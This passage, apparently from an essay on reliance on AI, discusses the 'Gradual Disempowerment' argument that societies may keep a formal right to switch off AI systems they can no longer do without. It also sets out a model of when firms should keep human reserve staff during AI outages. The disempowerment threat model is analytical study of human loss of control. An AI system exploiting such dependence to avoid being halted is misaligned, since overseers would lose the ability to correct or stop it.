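*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. People influence economies and governments partly through formal powers such as voting, buying and owning, and partly because those institutions can't run without human work. A government that needs workers' taxes and soldiers' loyalty has reason to attend to what they want. As AI does more of the work, that second kind of influence weakens, even if every formal power remains in place. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each firm or state adopts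 AI to avoid falling behind the others. On this view an electorate, much like the insurer's manager, could keep the legal right to switch off systems that it can no longer do without.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a conceptual argument, and going from one firm to a society is a big step. Halts still happen, but the suspension of Fable 5 and OpenAI's pause in September are weak tests of the argument because customers could still use other models. A stronger test would be an order to stop a system that most hospitals or banks used and could not replace. If the argument is right, officials would hesitate, or would exempt the users who depended on the system most, who also have the most to lose from a fault.

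### When no human reserve is the right choice

If outages are short and rare, a firm may do better to keep no reserve and spend the money on a better system. Gan and Gan's illustration supports this more strongly than its headline figures suggest. It assumes the checker is down a fifth of the time. During those interruptions, staff who rely on the strongest checker miss 41.3% of errors, against 23.0% for staff who rely on the weakest. Yet over the long run, including interruptions, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. Anthropic's reported downtime in early 2026 was much lower than a fifth, at about 1%.

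A firm can rely on this only if several conditions hold, one of which is that errors don't cluster in the interruptions. The long-run averages imply that staff with the strongest checker miss about 0.7% of errors while it is working, and those with the weakest miss about 13%. If the two organisations kept the same staff, the advantage would disappear once about 40% of all errors fell during interruptions, which in the illustration means errors arriving about 2.7 times as fast as usual. A botched software update could cause this by disabling the checker and introducing errors at the same time, and an attacker could cause it deliberately by waiting for the checker to fail.

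The work must also be able to wait until the AI is back and the backlog has cleared, unless something else, such as a tested second model, can cover it in time. Gan and Gan add that the human reserve can be small or even zero if a second check still works, the organisation can safely suspend the service, or outside experts can arrive before the next important decision.

Staff can sometimes make up for lost skill by being more cautious. If the team with the strongest checker wrongly flags 20% of sound items during an interruption instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. This creates four times as many false alarms to deal with, so it suits an organisation that can delay work but does little for one that is already overwhelmed.

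Another condition is that the firm bears the harm itself. An insurer that delays a payment by three days may lose £300,000, but its accounts don't include the harm to a family left without heating. If an outage caused £3 million of total harm without the handlers and £1 million with them, keeping them would prevent £2 million of harm each time, and one outage every two years would be enough to justify their cost. The insurer would still save money by letting them go, because it bears only part of that harm.

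An organisation can also set a minimum standard that holds during any interruption, however rare, and Gan and Gan calculate the cost in their illustration. Requiring staff always to be able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker raises the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. The organisation with the middle checker already meets the standard and pays 1.203. In this model, then, buying the best checker and paying for a human reserve is cheaper than using a worse checker. Without the standard, the reserve disappears because it doesn't pay for itself, even though the organisation could afford it.

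Keeping no reserve staff can make sense for each firm individually but still be a mistake for the industry as a whole. An insurer might reasonably plan to hire temporary claims handlers if its model were withdrawn for several weeks. But if its competitors use the same model and have made the same plan, they will all call the same agencies at once. Fewer experienced handlers will also be available each year, because no insurer has been training them.
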